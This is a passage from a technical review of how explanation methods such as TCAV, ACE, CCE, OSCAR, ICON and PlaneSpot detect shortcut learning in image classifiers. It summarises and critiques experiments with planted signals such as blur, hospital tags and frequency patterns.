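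Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two versions remained at the cue's location. In 80% to 89% of cases, this share fell before the replacement stopped working. In most cases, the replacement eventually had little effect at several consecutive layers, starting at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. This pattern appeared in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

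MCD is usually applied near the end of the network, where the activations at the dog's position may already contain information about the background. The effect of the blur could then appear in the "head" concept, or the remainder's heatmap could extend over the dog. Methods that pass each segment through the network separately prevent the lawn from affecting the ear's activations, but they also lose any contrast between the lawn and the ear.

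The experiments removed whole backgrounds or objects, so they don't show whether blur spreads in the same way. This would be easy to test, because the sharp original of each beagle photograph could serve as the version without the cue. However, the analyst would need to know what to change and where. Wang and Lu also propose a way to correct the network's reliance on a cue, but it requires a mask marking the cue's location. They leave cues without such a mask to future work.

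### Frequency shortcuts in HU-MCD's test classes

Wang and colleagues searched for frequency shortcuts in a ResNet50 trained on ten classes and found strong ones for airliner, Siamese cat, ox, zebra and container ship. All five are among the ten classes that Grobrügge and colleagues used to test HU-MCD. A smaller ResNet18 also had a shortcut for frog, which corresponds to HU-MCD's "tailed frog". HU-MCD may therefore have described some classes by their visible parts while the classifier relied on a small set of frequencies.

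The overlap is only suggestive, because the networks were different. HU-MCD explained a ResNet50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A network that distinguishes only ten classes can rely on simpler features, because fewer other classes share them. Wang and colleagues found strong shortcuts for 18 classes in a ResNet50 trained on all 1,000 classes, but those 18 may not include any of HU-MCD's test classes.

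If the zebra shortcut consists of stripes, HU-MCD could also show it as a piece of striped skin. To find out whether HU-MCD misses frequency shortcuts, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same network, change the selected frequencies, and check whether the concepts' contributions change along with the logit.

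## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Frequency searches such as HFSS have to find a shortcut before anyone can check whether an explanation shows it. If experimenters plant the shortcut in the training data themselves, they already know what a correct explanation should show.

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in collections of images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur of the background. The three collections were 12,282 hand X-rays for training, sorted into five stages of growth from infancy to after puberty; 5,778 knee X-rays with arthritis grades from 0 to 4; and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal marked a single class, such as pre-puberty for the hands or grade 2 for the knees.

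A network trained on such images could still ignore the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and recorded the share that the network then assigned to the marked class. For example, if the network places none of 200 untagged hand X-rays in pre-puberty, but places 180 of them there once the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

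### Comparing spurious and normal networks

With both kinds of network available, Adebayo and colleagues could judge an explanation method by comparing its explanations in pairs:

| Measure | First explanation | Second explanation | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network, image with the signal | The ideal explanation, which marks only the signal | The method finds a signal that the analyst already suspects |
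| Cause for concern | Spurious network, ordinary image | Normal network, ordinary image | The method gives no warning if the analyst has no images with the signal |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the signal | Spurious network, image with the signal | The method may blame the signal even when the network ignores it |

The cause-for-concern measure corresponds to the case where the engineer with the arthritis network has X-rays without tags. It is generous to the explanation method, because she has no normal network to compare hers with.

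Adebayo and colleagues first tested four kinds of saliency map. They measured similarity with SSIM, a score for how alike two images look, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four kinds of map on the known-signal measure:

| Images | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
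| Dog photographs | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

The maps therefore matched the ideal much better for the tag than for the blur. Part of the gap may arise because the ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely black, so any mostly dark map resembles it, while the ideal map for a blurred background covers a large area. The blur figures are also uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in hand X-rays, under a label that seems to describe the same comparison.

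A good match doesn't prove that the network relies on the tag, either. For dog photographs with the tag, simple gradient maps from normal networks scored 0.76 against the ideal, compared with 0.71 for those from spurious networks. Seeing the tag highlighted in such a map therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of network produced it.

On ordinary images, three of the four kinds of map differed considerably between normal and spurious networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag experiments. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. Their conclusion is reasonable because two normal networks might also produce different maps, and a difference between maps doesn't identify a tag that the images don't contain.

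### TCAV with and without the right concept

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues supplied the concepts themselves. For the hand images, they chose six regions that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. They used 325 radiologist-annotated images per concept and trained each concept's linear classifier 100 times. They also tested the planted signals as concepts. They compared sets of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

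When TCAV tested for the tag or the stripes, it detected the network's reliance on them. When it tested for the blur, the result was not significant, although the spurious scores had confirmed that these networks used the blur. This is the most direct evidence that a concept method can miss blur even when someone thinks to test for it.

When they left out the planted signal and compared only the ordinary concepts, the scores of spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly for any of the three signals. Someone who tested only joints and bones would have had no reason to suspect a tag. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but they could plausibly be similar because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives. If a network learns to rely on a tag, the finger-joint concept could lose most of its influence on the logit and keep the same score, as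 long as the remaining influence is positive.

A measure that includes size might detect the loss. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a method that scores concepts for black-box classifiers, and tests it with a planted shortcut whose rate rises from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. As the classifiers came to prefer the shortcut, the average size of the scores for real concepts fell. The correlation between this average and a measure of the classifiers' preference was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. But the experiment compares results across 11 shortcut rates, while the engineer has only one network, so she wouldn't know whether its scores for bones were unusually low.

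### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants learned in advance that the network might rely on spurious signals and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad maps (saliency maps averaged over noisy copies of an image), TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or no explanation at all. The table gives the median answers:

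| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who had both TCAV scores and a warning gave the spurious network a median rating of 2, and were the only group to rate it below 3, the middle of the scale. The median was 3 for TCAV users without a warning and 4 for people with no explanation, whether or not they had a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the signal, and that TCAV helped those who did, provided the signal was visible.

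The medians, however, suggest that TCAV explanations made people somewhat more cautious even without a warning. TCAV users rated the spurious network one point below the normal one whether or not they had been warned. The warning lowered their ratings of both networks by a point, which put the spurious one below the middle of the scale, so some of the apparent success may be general suspicion. Medians of whole-number answers are also coarse. For example, people who had a warning but no explanation rated the spurious network higher than the normal one.

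### How much of this applies to automatic discovery

These experiments tested TCAV with concepts that people supplied, not ACE or its successors. TCAV failed to reveal an unknown signal because the supplied concepts did not include it. Discovery methods are meant to find such missing concepts, so they would fail in the same way only if they also missed the signal.

The failure with known blur is more worrying for ACE, which also scores its concepts with TCAV. If a set of images that people chose for their blur doesn't produce a useful score, a cluster of blurred lawn segments may not either. This is an inference, and it is weaker for methods that measure importance differently, such as CRAFT and MCD. A lack of location alone can't explain the failure, because the blur covered only the background.

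Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step of ACE directly by running several segmentation algorithms on images with the planted signals and checking how often the signal became its own segment. Segmentation was ineffective for the blur and for the clearly visible stripes. Even the tag became a distinct segment in only 25% of the examples.

That share could be too small for ACE's filters. A sample of 50 images would include 12 or 13 with a separate tag. Even if ACE isolated the tag at all three resolutions in each of them, there would be at most 39 tag segments. A cluster of only these segments would be too small, and come from too few images, to pass any of ACE's three rules. A cluster might still pass if it also included segments that contain the tag and some of its surroundings.

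The test stopped after segmentation, so it doesn't show what grouping and scoring would have produced. A signal can influence a concept without having its own segment. For example, when a blurred background makes every piece of lawn blurry, the blur can influence the lawn concept.

### Does visibility make the difference?

Adebayo and colleagues cite *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) as evidence that saliency methods fail on non-visible artefacts, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues found a broader problem in that paper. They planted five signals in photographs of birds: blur around the edge of the picture, a darker centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark.

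They used an unusually strict method to make a network depend on the signal. In the main experiment, they assigned one of two labels to each photograph at random, so a network that used only the bird could do no better than chance. They then added the signal to every photograph with one label and to none with the other. A network that labels new photographs correctly more than 95% of the time must therefore be using the signal. Of 100 networks, 70 reached this accuracy.

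For each of these networks, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of a saliency map that fell in the region where the signal could appear:

share = (sum of |sᵢ| inside the region) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image)

Here sᵢ is the value the map gives to pixel i. The share should be close to 100%, since nothing outside the region helps to predict the label. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40% in that case.

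They also varied how visible each signal was, for example with blurs with standard deviations from 2 to 10 pixels and watermarks with letters from 7 to 15 pixels high. Of the combinations of saliency method and signal, only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently as the signal became easier to see, so making a signal more visible to people doesn't necessarily make it more visible in a saliency map.

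The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network responds to the watermark and defaults to the other label when there is none, so a map has nothing to highlight in that case. Blur may pose a similar problem because a blurred region lacks fine detail, although their experiments don't test this explanation.

Real shortcuts usually exist alongside features that are relevant to the task. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept the original label with probability r and swapped it otherwise. They calculated from Shapley values that a perfect classifier's explanation should give the planted signal at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or at least 0.7 when r is 0.8. As r increased, SHAP gave less credit to the watermark, as expected, but not to the other signals.

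Their strict design also exposes a weakness in planting a shortcut without changing the labels. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and others in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. A network trained on those pictures did well when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal, so an explanation that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment, a high spurious score proves that the tag can change the network's answer, but not that the network ignores the bones. The ideal explanation there marks only the tag, so comparing maps with it may penalise those that correctly include a bone.

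Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their explanation method before using it on a real network, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it.

### ACE on tissue from two laboratories

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) came close to such a dry run for ACE in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*. They ran the whole procedure on networks that classify microscope images of skin tissue, with several planted biases, including a low-level signal.

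For this test, all the melanoma images came from one collection and all the images of other skin cancers came from another. The collections differed in how laboratories had stained and digitised the tissue. One came from a microscope camera at 10 times magnification. Sauter and colleagues had shrunk the other from 40 times, which may also have changed its fine detail. A network trained on the unadjusted images classified every test image correctly. When the researchers evened out the colours and varied them at random during training, a network reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 94.3%.

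For the network trained on adjusted images, ACE returned two significant concepts, both showing cell nuclei and the tissue around them. For the other network, it returned one, with a TCAV score of 1. The image pieces in that concept varied in cell shape and texture but all came from the melanoma collection. Sauter and colleagues conclude that ACE correctly identified the bias, though they admit the bias might be hard to recognise by eye.

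This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the concept represents staining. All the melanoma images came from one collection, which contained only melanoma images, so a concept for genuine melanoma tissue would also have contained pieces from only that collection. If ACE took its pieces from melanoma images alone, as it normally does when explaining a class, this outcome was guaranteed. The variety of cells in the pieces is some evidence for staining. The researchers could have tested this further by recolouring the melanoma images to match the other collection and checking whether the concept's activation and the melanoma logit both fell.

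A pathologist who saw only the concept could easily have called it "melanoma". Sauter and colleagues used a list to trace the pieces to their source, and compared them with pieces from the other collection, which were brighter on average and less varied in colour. This comparison showed the difference, but the concept itself did not include those pieces from the other collection. Guided Grad-CAM, a saliency method, was no clearer, because it highlighted the lower edge of the image although the staining affected all of it.

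Sauter and colleagues also had to change the procedure. Cell size matters in pathology, so they did not enlarge the pieces. ACE grouped pieces by position when it used activations from convolutional layers, so the team used a fully connected layer near the output instead. Their experiments also confirmed that grey padding can mislead ACE in practice. The networks treated the outlines of the padded pieces as a sign of cancer, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. Covering random parts of the training images with grey solved the problem, but this requires retraining the network.

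ACE may not do as well with blur. A colour difference survives when ACE cuts out a small piece of an image and enlarges it, but enlarging a sharp piece makes it look soft. No published experiment seems to have tested ACE, ICE, CRAFT, HU-MCD or a sparse autoencoder on a network trained to rely on planted blur, noise or a frequency pattern.

### Shortcuts that occupy a region

Automatic discovery succeeds more clearly when the shortcut is something people can point to in the image. In another experiment, Sauter and colleagues drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every image with cancer. ACE returned a concept whose pieces all showed the square, which any pathologist would recognise as foreign to the tissue. But three other concepts for cancer also scored 1, so a person still had to look through them to find the square.

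The concept also didn't show that the square was always in the same corner. ACE displays its pieces without their surroundings, so Sauter and colleagues left out one bias that depended on position in the image. They also exclude such biases from their conclusion that ACE is valid for discovering bias. They describe their study as a first demonstration that doesn't measure how well ACE works.

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) tests whether the discovered patterns affect the predictions. It applies automatic concept discovery to a network trained with shortcuts, using a recent benchmark for spurious correlations. The candidate concepts predicted the label while the shortcut was present in the data, but stopped doing so when the data changed. Weakening the concepts changed how much the predictions relied on them, which is stronger evidence of reliance than a high importance score.

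The same study used each concept's examples to look for that concept in a network trained without the shortcut. That network could also distinguish the patterns, and they became predictive again when the shortcut returned to the data. A discovered cluster therefore shows what a network represents, but further tests are needed to show whether the network relies on it. Wang and Lu point out that, conversely, information may affect the output before a linear classifier can easily read it from the activations. A method that depends on linear classifiers, such as TCAV, could then miss a signal at a layer where it already affects the output.

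*Representation Is Not Reliance* used localised visual patterns as shortcuts. They remained traceable through most layers and weakened only at the end, where the network averages over positions. The experiment gives good reason to trust automatic discovery with such patterns, but it does not show whether the method would isolate a signal spread across an image.

Researchers have also found likely shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network trained on PlantVillage, a collection of 54,323 leaf photographs in 38 classes. The network was 95% accurate on test images. Many of its highest-scoring concepts, such as spots on diseased leaves and vein patterns on healthy ones, made biological sense.

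Others came from the background. Photographs of apple scab tended to have a uniform, light purple background, while those of spider mite damage on tomato leaves had a darker, grey-brown one. ACE also returned the leaves' shadows, for both diseased and healthy classes. Background colour and lighting are partly low-level properties, but ACE found them here because plain background and shadow form areas of even colour, which SLIC can easily cut out.

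Amara and colleagues interpret these concepts as biases in the network, but they did not change the backgrounds to confirm that the predictions depended on them. They also found that the most important concepts were mostly background in the classes that the network recognised least reliably, which is ambiguous. A shortcut should help with test images from the same collection, so the backgrounds of these classes may have been poor clues, perhaps because other classes shared them. They propose more varied backgrounds in the training data, and plan to test ACE on photographs with real-world backgrounds and on other kinds of network. Moving an apple scab leaf onto the grey-brown background and recording both logits would be a simpler first check.

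## Methods that can expose signals without a visible region

Some methods start from whole images, labels or the classifier's mistakes instead of segments, so a signal that spreads over an image can affect their results. They differ in how much the user has to suspect in advance, and in whether the result identifies the signal or only shows that one exists.

### A vocabulary that includes blur

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents a method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), designed to find the causes of a classifier's mistake from a single misclassified image. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a pathologist whose downloaded network does badly on his images because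 their hues differ from those in the training data.

The user supplies the image, its correct class and a concept bank. The bank that Abid and colleagues built for photographs has 170 concepts. Most are objects, places and textures, but some are image qualities, such as "blurriness" and "greenness". As in TCAV, each concept's direction in the activations comes from a linear classifier, trained here on 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. Abid and colleagues dropped two concepts whose classifiers were less than 70% accurate on new images.

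CCE then searches for the amount wᵢ of each concept that would correct the mistake. With f(x) for the activations and h for the rest of the network, it minimises

CE(y, h(f(x) + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)) + α · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + β · ‖w‖

Here y is the correct class, and CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the network gives that class a high probability. Each vᵢ is a concept's direction, scaled so that wᵢ = 1 adds the largest amount found in the images used to learn the concept. The other terms keep the changes few and small. CCE also never adds a concept the image already contains, removes one it lacks, or goes beyond the most extreme example.

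The dog-breed network that treats a soft background as a sign of a beagle might misclassify a beagle on a lawn in sharp focus as a terrier, with the terrier logit 3 points higher than the beagle logit. If one unit of "blurriness" closes this gap by 5 points and one unit of "grass" closes it by 1 point, 0.6 units of blurriness would make the logits equal, while grass would need 3 units, probably beyond its limit. CCE would therefore give "blurriness" a large positive score.

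This example is hypothetical, but Abid and colleagues ran a similar test with visible shortcuts. They trained 20 networks on photographs of five animals. In each network's training photographs, one animal always appeared with the same object or surface, such as dogs with snow. They then explained 50 misclassified photographs of that animal without the shortcut. CCE ranked the shortcut among its top three concepts 95% of the time, compared with 4% for a network trained without it. TCAV's directional derivative, applied to single images, ranked it in the top three only 0.3% of the time, although Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to explain whole classes.

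None of the 20 companions was a low-level signal. To test one, Abid and colleagues took a photograph of a Granny Smith apple that a network had classified correctly and gradually turned it grey. As the colour faded, the probability of "Granny Smith" fell and the score for "greenness" rose. The same trend appeared on average across 25 apple photographs, though a few did not follow it. Photographs of a robin and a strawberry gave a similar result for "redness". Greenness is a real property of these apples rather than a shortcut, but the test shows that CCE can identify a change to a whole image if the bank contains the right concept.

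Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to a network that classifies photographs of 114 skin conditions. They added eight concepts to the bank, including brightness, contrast and three kinds of blur, and created the blurred examples with software. For one misclassified photograph, CCE indicated that less blur would correct the mistake, and a dermatologist found this plausible. CCE made the correction in the network's activations, so confirming it would require a sharper photograph of the same skin. The blur here was also a defect that misled the network, whereas a shortcut based on blur would help it classify images like those in its training set.

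When Abid and colleagues removed the correct concept from the bank, CCE usually returned related ones. Without "bed", the top five for dogs included "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard". Without "snow", the top five were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", which are poorer hints. A user might suspect winter roads from that list, but could hardly be sure. If a bank lacked "blurriness", CCE might instead return objects that are often out of focus in photographs.

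A concept in the bank may also have the wrong name. *Hide and Seek* reports that 27 of the 170 concepts have wrongly labelled examples. They include "clock" and "blotchy", whose linear classifiers were 90% and 97% accurate. High accuracy shows that the examples have something in common, but not that the label describes it. "Blurriness" and "greenness" are not among the 27.

### Changing the whole image

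Turning the apple grey lowers the probability, which shows that the network used colour, regardless of the concept scores. The same simple test works for blur, noise, compression and frequency content. The user applies one change to every test image and compares the predictions before and after.

The result depends on which errors appear as well as how many. The table gives invented figures for the beagle network, tested on equal numbers of photographs of ten breeds:

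| Test images | Beagles recognised | Other breeds recognised | Other breeds called "beagle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 94% | 1% |
| Compressed | 93% | 91% | 1% |
| Blurred | 95% | 41% | 52% |

Overall accuracy falls from about 94% to 46% when the images are blurry. Beagles are hardly affected, but 52% of the dogs from other breeds are classified as beagles. Only about 7% would be if the 59% that are misclassified were spread evenly across the nine wrong answers. Blur therefore counts as evidence for the beagle class. The drop in accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because blur removes detail that any network might need to tell breeds apart.

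Repeating the test with weaker and stronger blur would show whether the effect grows smoothly, as it did when the apple turned grey. If a mask of the dog is available, the user can also blur only the background to find out which part of the image matters.

This kind of test requires no concept examples and no access to activations. The user also doesn't have to suspect blur beforehand, because standard software can apply a range of common image defects. The test misses any signal that the chosen changes don't affect, and the trace a camera leaves in its images is harder to alter than JPEG quality.

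Researchers have tested altering whole images on low-level signals more directly than the other approaches described here. Examples include the recompression experiments of Stojnić and colleagues and the frequency search HFSS. The alterations can also introduce new patterns, as filtering may have done in the window-screen example. A useful control is to test the same altered images on a network that has learned the same task without the suspected shortcut.

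### Generating an image of another class

In a generative counterfactual, a second neural network determines what changes in the image. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that turns an image into a series of realistic variations, across which the classifier's probability of a class gradually rises or falls. The generator learns to preserve whatever does not affect that probability. The user needs images to train the generator, but no list of suspected features.

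Suppose a generator alters photographs of terriers so that the dog-breed network classifies them as beagles. If the background becomes softer each time, a person comparing each pair side by side may notice the change, even if it would not stand out in a single photograph.

Measurement can help if the change is too faint to see. The analyst can compute the strength of each spatial frequency in the background before and after the change, then average the ratio over many image pairs. If the ratios follow the curve for a Gaussian blur, the analyst can identify the signal as a blur.

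The generator may also change the ears, the coat and the lawn, because these appear with beagles in its training images. The analyst would have to alter each one separately to find out which the classifier uses. Generators can soften an image or leave artifacts. To measure this effect, the analyst can have the generator rebuild each photograph without changing its class, then compare the altered image with the rebuilt version instead of the original.

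A realistic image also may not show the shortcut the classifier actually uses. If the generator can't reproduce a faint compression trace, it has to change the predicted class by altering a different feature, and the image would show that feature instead.

### Labels for signals that people cannot see

Records can show which images are likely to contain a signal even when nobody can describe it. For example, neural networks can predict a patient's sex from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify features that would let them do the same reliably. Hospitals usually record the patient's sex, so they can test for the signal without knowing what it looks like.

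*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in a method called OSCAR. It compares the network under audit, a second network trained on the same task with images in which the attribute is balanced across the classes, and a third trained to predict the attribute. For each network, OSCAR computes a saliency map for every test image, divides the maps into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It then combines the network's rankings into one.

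If the audited network ranks regions much as the attribute network does, it may rely on the attribute. The rankings could also be similar because some regions matter for almost any task. A partial correlation corrects for this by removing what both rankings share with the balanced network's ranking. If the two rankings correlate at 0.7 with each other, but each correlates at 0.8 with the balanced network's ranking, the partial correlation is only 0.17.

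Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, with sex as the attribute. They report that its correlations reflect how strongly the attribute predicted the label in training, and can distinguish localised shortcut features from diffuse ones. OSCAR outputs only these correlations and a map of the regions involved, so it doesn't identify the visual property in those regions.

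The same procedure could use a label such as "blurred" or "scanner A". It would still depend on saliency maps, which often performed poorly in the planted-signal tests of Zhou and colleagues. Combining rankings by region makes most sense when a region shows the same thing in every image, as in aligned scans. In dog photographs, the same corner might show a tree in one image and an ear in another.

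ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) doesn't use regions at all. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, start from a few hundred images with labels for many concepts and for the outcome, the answer that the network should predict. ICON looks for a combination of labels and a combination of activations that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search. It then divides the variance in the layer so that

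shares of the concepts + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

When two labels overlap, ICON credits their shared part to the one with the larger weight. This is meant to keep a concept from scoring high only because it correlates with something the network uses.

To test this, Rane and colleagues inserted an image of a microscope lens into photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained ten networks with different proportions of altered images. As the proportion rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's share of the total importance ICON gave to labels in the final layer rose from about 0% to 43%. They then took the network trained without the lens and ran it on test images in which the lens strongly predicted melanoma. ICON assigned the lens less than 1%, while a linear classifier's score for it reached 12%.

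In another experiment, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on people selected so that sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The selected group was smaller, which may explain some of the fall, but the result fits ICON's explanation. An audit can therefore expose a feature that people can't see, if someone has recorded a label for it.

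### Groups of mistakes

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a method for finding blindspots, which are groups of related images on which a classifier does much worse than on others. PlaneSpot uses only the classifier and a set of images with correct class labels, so it doesn't need concept labels.

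PlaneSpot takes the activations of one class's images just before the output and compresses them to two coordinates. The classifier's confidence in the correct class becomes a third. A clustering algorithm then groups the images and chooses the number of groups automatically. PlaneSpot ranks each group by

importance = error rate × number of errors

Suppose the test set includes ten photographs of beagles with sharp backgrounds, and the network misclassifies all of them. If they form a group, its importance is its error rate times its number of errors, or 1 × 10 = 10. A group of 50 puppies with 12 errors has an importance of 0.24 × 12 = 2.88, so the beagle group ranks higher.

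Nobody has to suspect blur for this to happen, and no step cuts or enlarges the images. The user would still have to work out what the ten photographs have in common. They look like ordinary pictures of beagles and differ from the rest in not being blurred. A person could easily notice that several show a beach and mistake the sand for the common feature.

The method also finds a shortcut only when the shortcut causes mistakes. If every beagle in the test set has a soft background, the shortcut works each time and produces no group with a high error rate. The engineer with the arthritis network would need X-rays from a hospital that doesn't print the tag, or that prints it on X-rays of different grades.

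Plumb and colleagues built a test bed called SpotCheck to measure how many real blindspots such methods find. It trains a network to detect squares in simple generated pictures, which vary in background and in the shapes, sizes, colours and textures of their objects. To create a blindspot, SpotCheck gives the wrong label to every training image with a particular combination of features, such as both a square and a circle. The network learns the wrong answer for that combination, so the experimenters know where it will fail.

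The SpotCheck evaluation used 100 tests, each with one to three blindspots, and included checks that the networks were almost always right outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. PlaneSpot was competitive with existing methods and often did better, and further experiments with 100,000 ordinary photographs supported the trends. SpotCheck applies colour and texture to visible objects, so it doesn't measure whether PlaneSpot can group images by blur or compression.

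Plumb and colleagues also require the images in a blindspot to share something people can understand. A group that shares only a faint pixel pattern wouldn't count as a success, even if PlaneSpot isolated it perfectly.

### Using gradients to pick out suspicious concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, by Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues at the University of Hamburg, also uses a classifier's mistakes, but explains them with discovered concepts. The method cuts images into square crops and factors the activations, as CRAFT does. The paper tests the concepts on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

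Their reasoning starts from the two kinds of error. If the network misses a waterbird, the bird is still in the picture, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the water. If it calls a landbird a waterbird, the water is a likely cause. For each mistake, the method changes the activations in the direction that most quickly corrects the prediction, then recalculates which concepts are active. A concept's bias score is

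S = ½ · (share of missed cases where it appears + share of false alarms where it disappears)

with any changes in the opposite direction subtracted. Suppose a "sea" concept is active in 2 of 10 missed waterbirds before the change and in 9 afterwards, a gain of 0.7. It is active in 8 of 10 false alarms before and in 2 afterwards, a loss of 0.6. Its score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use to flag a concept.

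Removing the flagged concepts from the activations raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This is good evidence that the method found something the network relied on, without needing labels for the backgrounds.

Some of the supporting claims are weaker. The flagged concepts correlated with the background at an average strength of 0.389 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.154 for other concepts. Vitry and colleagues call this correlation high and give a value of 0.977, but that is the share of comparisons that were statistically significant. They also chose the threshold and other settings using the known answer for Waterbirds.

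They reused these settings on photographs of faces, which is a fairer test. The network had to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut was gender. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The advantage over random removal is unclear, because random removal gave 45.4% with an uncertainty of 17.9 percentage points. The flagged concepts seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender is spread over a face, and that a method based on crops can't represent it as a single direction.

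In another test, on coloured digits, the method reportedly found concepts aligned with the colour, though removing them had mixed effects. The method has not been shown to find blur. It crops and enlarges images in the same way as CRAFT, so it could lose the difference between blurred and sharp backgrounds before it uses the gradients.

### Measuring what the concepts leave out

ICON's unexplained share can indicate that the supplied labels are inadequate. Like MCD's remainder, it measures how much is missing but doesn't identify what. Rane and colleagues add that the share combines concepts that the user left out with concepts that the network encodes in a way a linear method can't capture.

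Rane and colleagues supplied 30 concepts, including scanner settings and the date of the scan, to explain the predictions of a network that estimated people's age from brain scans. Age accounted for about 77% of the variance in the final prediction, and 22% remained unexplained. The network's average error was 2.89 years, so its predictions must have varied for reasons other than age. The unexplained 22% may include a hidden shortcut, real differences in how people's brains age, or plain error.

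The unexplained share can also be small when an important shortcut is missing from the labels, because ICON includes the outcome among them. Suppose a network's logit depends entirely on a hospital tag, and the user supplies only the outcome as a label. If the tag and the outcome have a correlation of 0.9 in the test images, ICON attributes 0.9², or 81%, to the outcome and leaves 19% unexplained. If they always coincide, ICON attributes everything to the outcome, and the network appears to have learned the task perfectly.

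This follows from the method's design rather than from a published test. Completeness scores have the same weakness.

*Hide and Seek* provides a different kind of warning, which is that the concepts that ought to matter become less important. The user names the concepts, such as "smiling". A network trained to match images with text finds the 50 images that best fit each name, then selects the best-fitting patches in each, which cover about 7% of the image. The method hides these patches and records how far the classifier's probability falls. If hiding a smile lowers the probability of "male" from 0.9 to 0.6, the smile's score for that image is 0.3.

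In the planted-shortcut experiment, the average size of these scores fell as networks came to rely on the shortcut, while TCAV's scores showed no significant relationship with that reliance. The shortcut was a block of solid colour in a fixed position, with one colour for each class, so the experiment didn't test a diffuse signal. But the warning is a drop in the influence of smiles and other familiar concepts, so it might also work when the shortcut is invisible, if the user has another network for comparison.

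The method can't easily score blur as a concept. Its stated limitations exclude concepts without a location, such as lighting, because there is no region to hide. It can retrieve blurry pictures. In one example that used "blurry" with photographs of skateboards, its three top-ranked images had visible motion blur, while TCAV's top three did not. But to measure the effect of blur, it would have to sharpen the patches while leaving their content in place. It can instead fill them with black, white, an average colour or noise, shift their hue, or blur them further.

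### Finding a signal and identifying it

The methods that need the least suspicion usually leave the most for people to interpret:

| Method | Can it find a signal nobody suspected? | Can it identify the signal? | Tests on low-level signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | Only if the bank contains it or something similar | Yes, by the concept's name | Loss of colour, and blur as a defect |
| Changes to the whole image | If a routine set of changes affects it | Yes, if the change alters only one property | Compression and frequency content |
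| Generative counterfactuals | Yes, if the generator can reproduce it | If people or measurements can recognise the change | Unclear |
| OSCAR | No, it needs labels for the attribute | Only the attribute and the regions involved | Sex in medical scans, but not blur |
| PlaneSpot | Yes, if it causes a group of mistakes | No | Colour and texture of objects |
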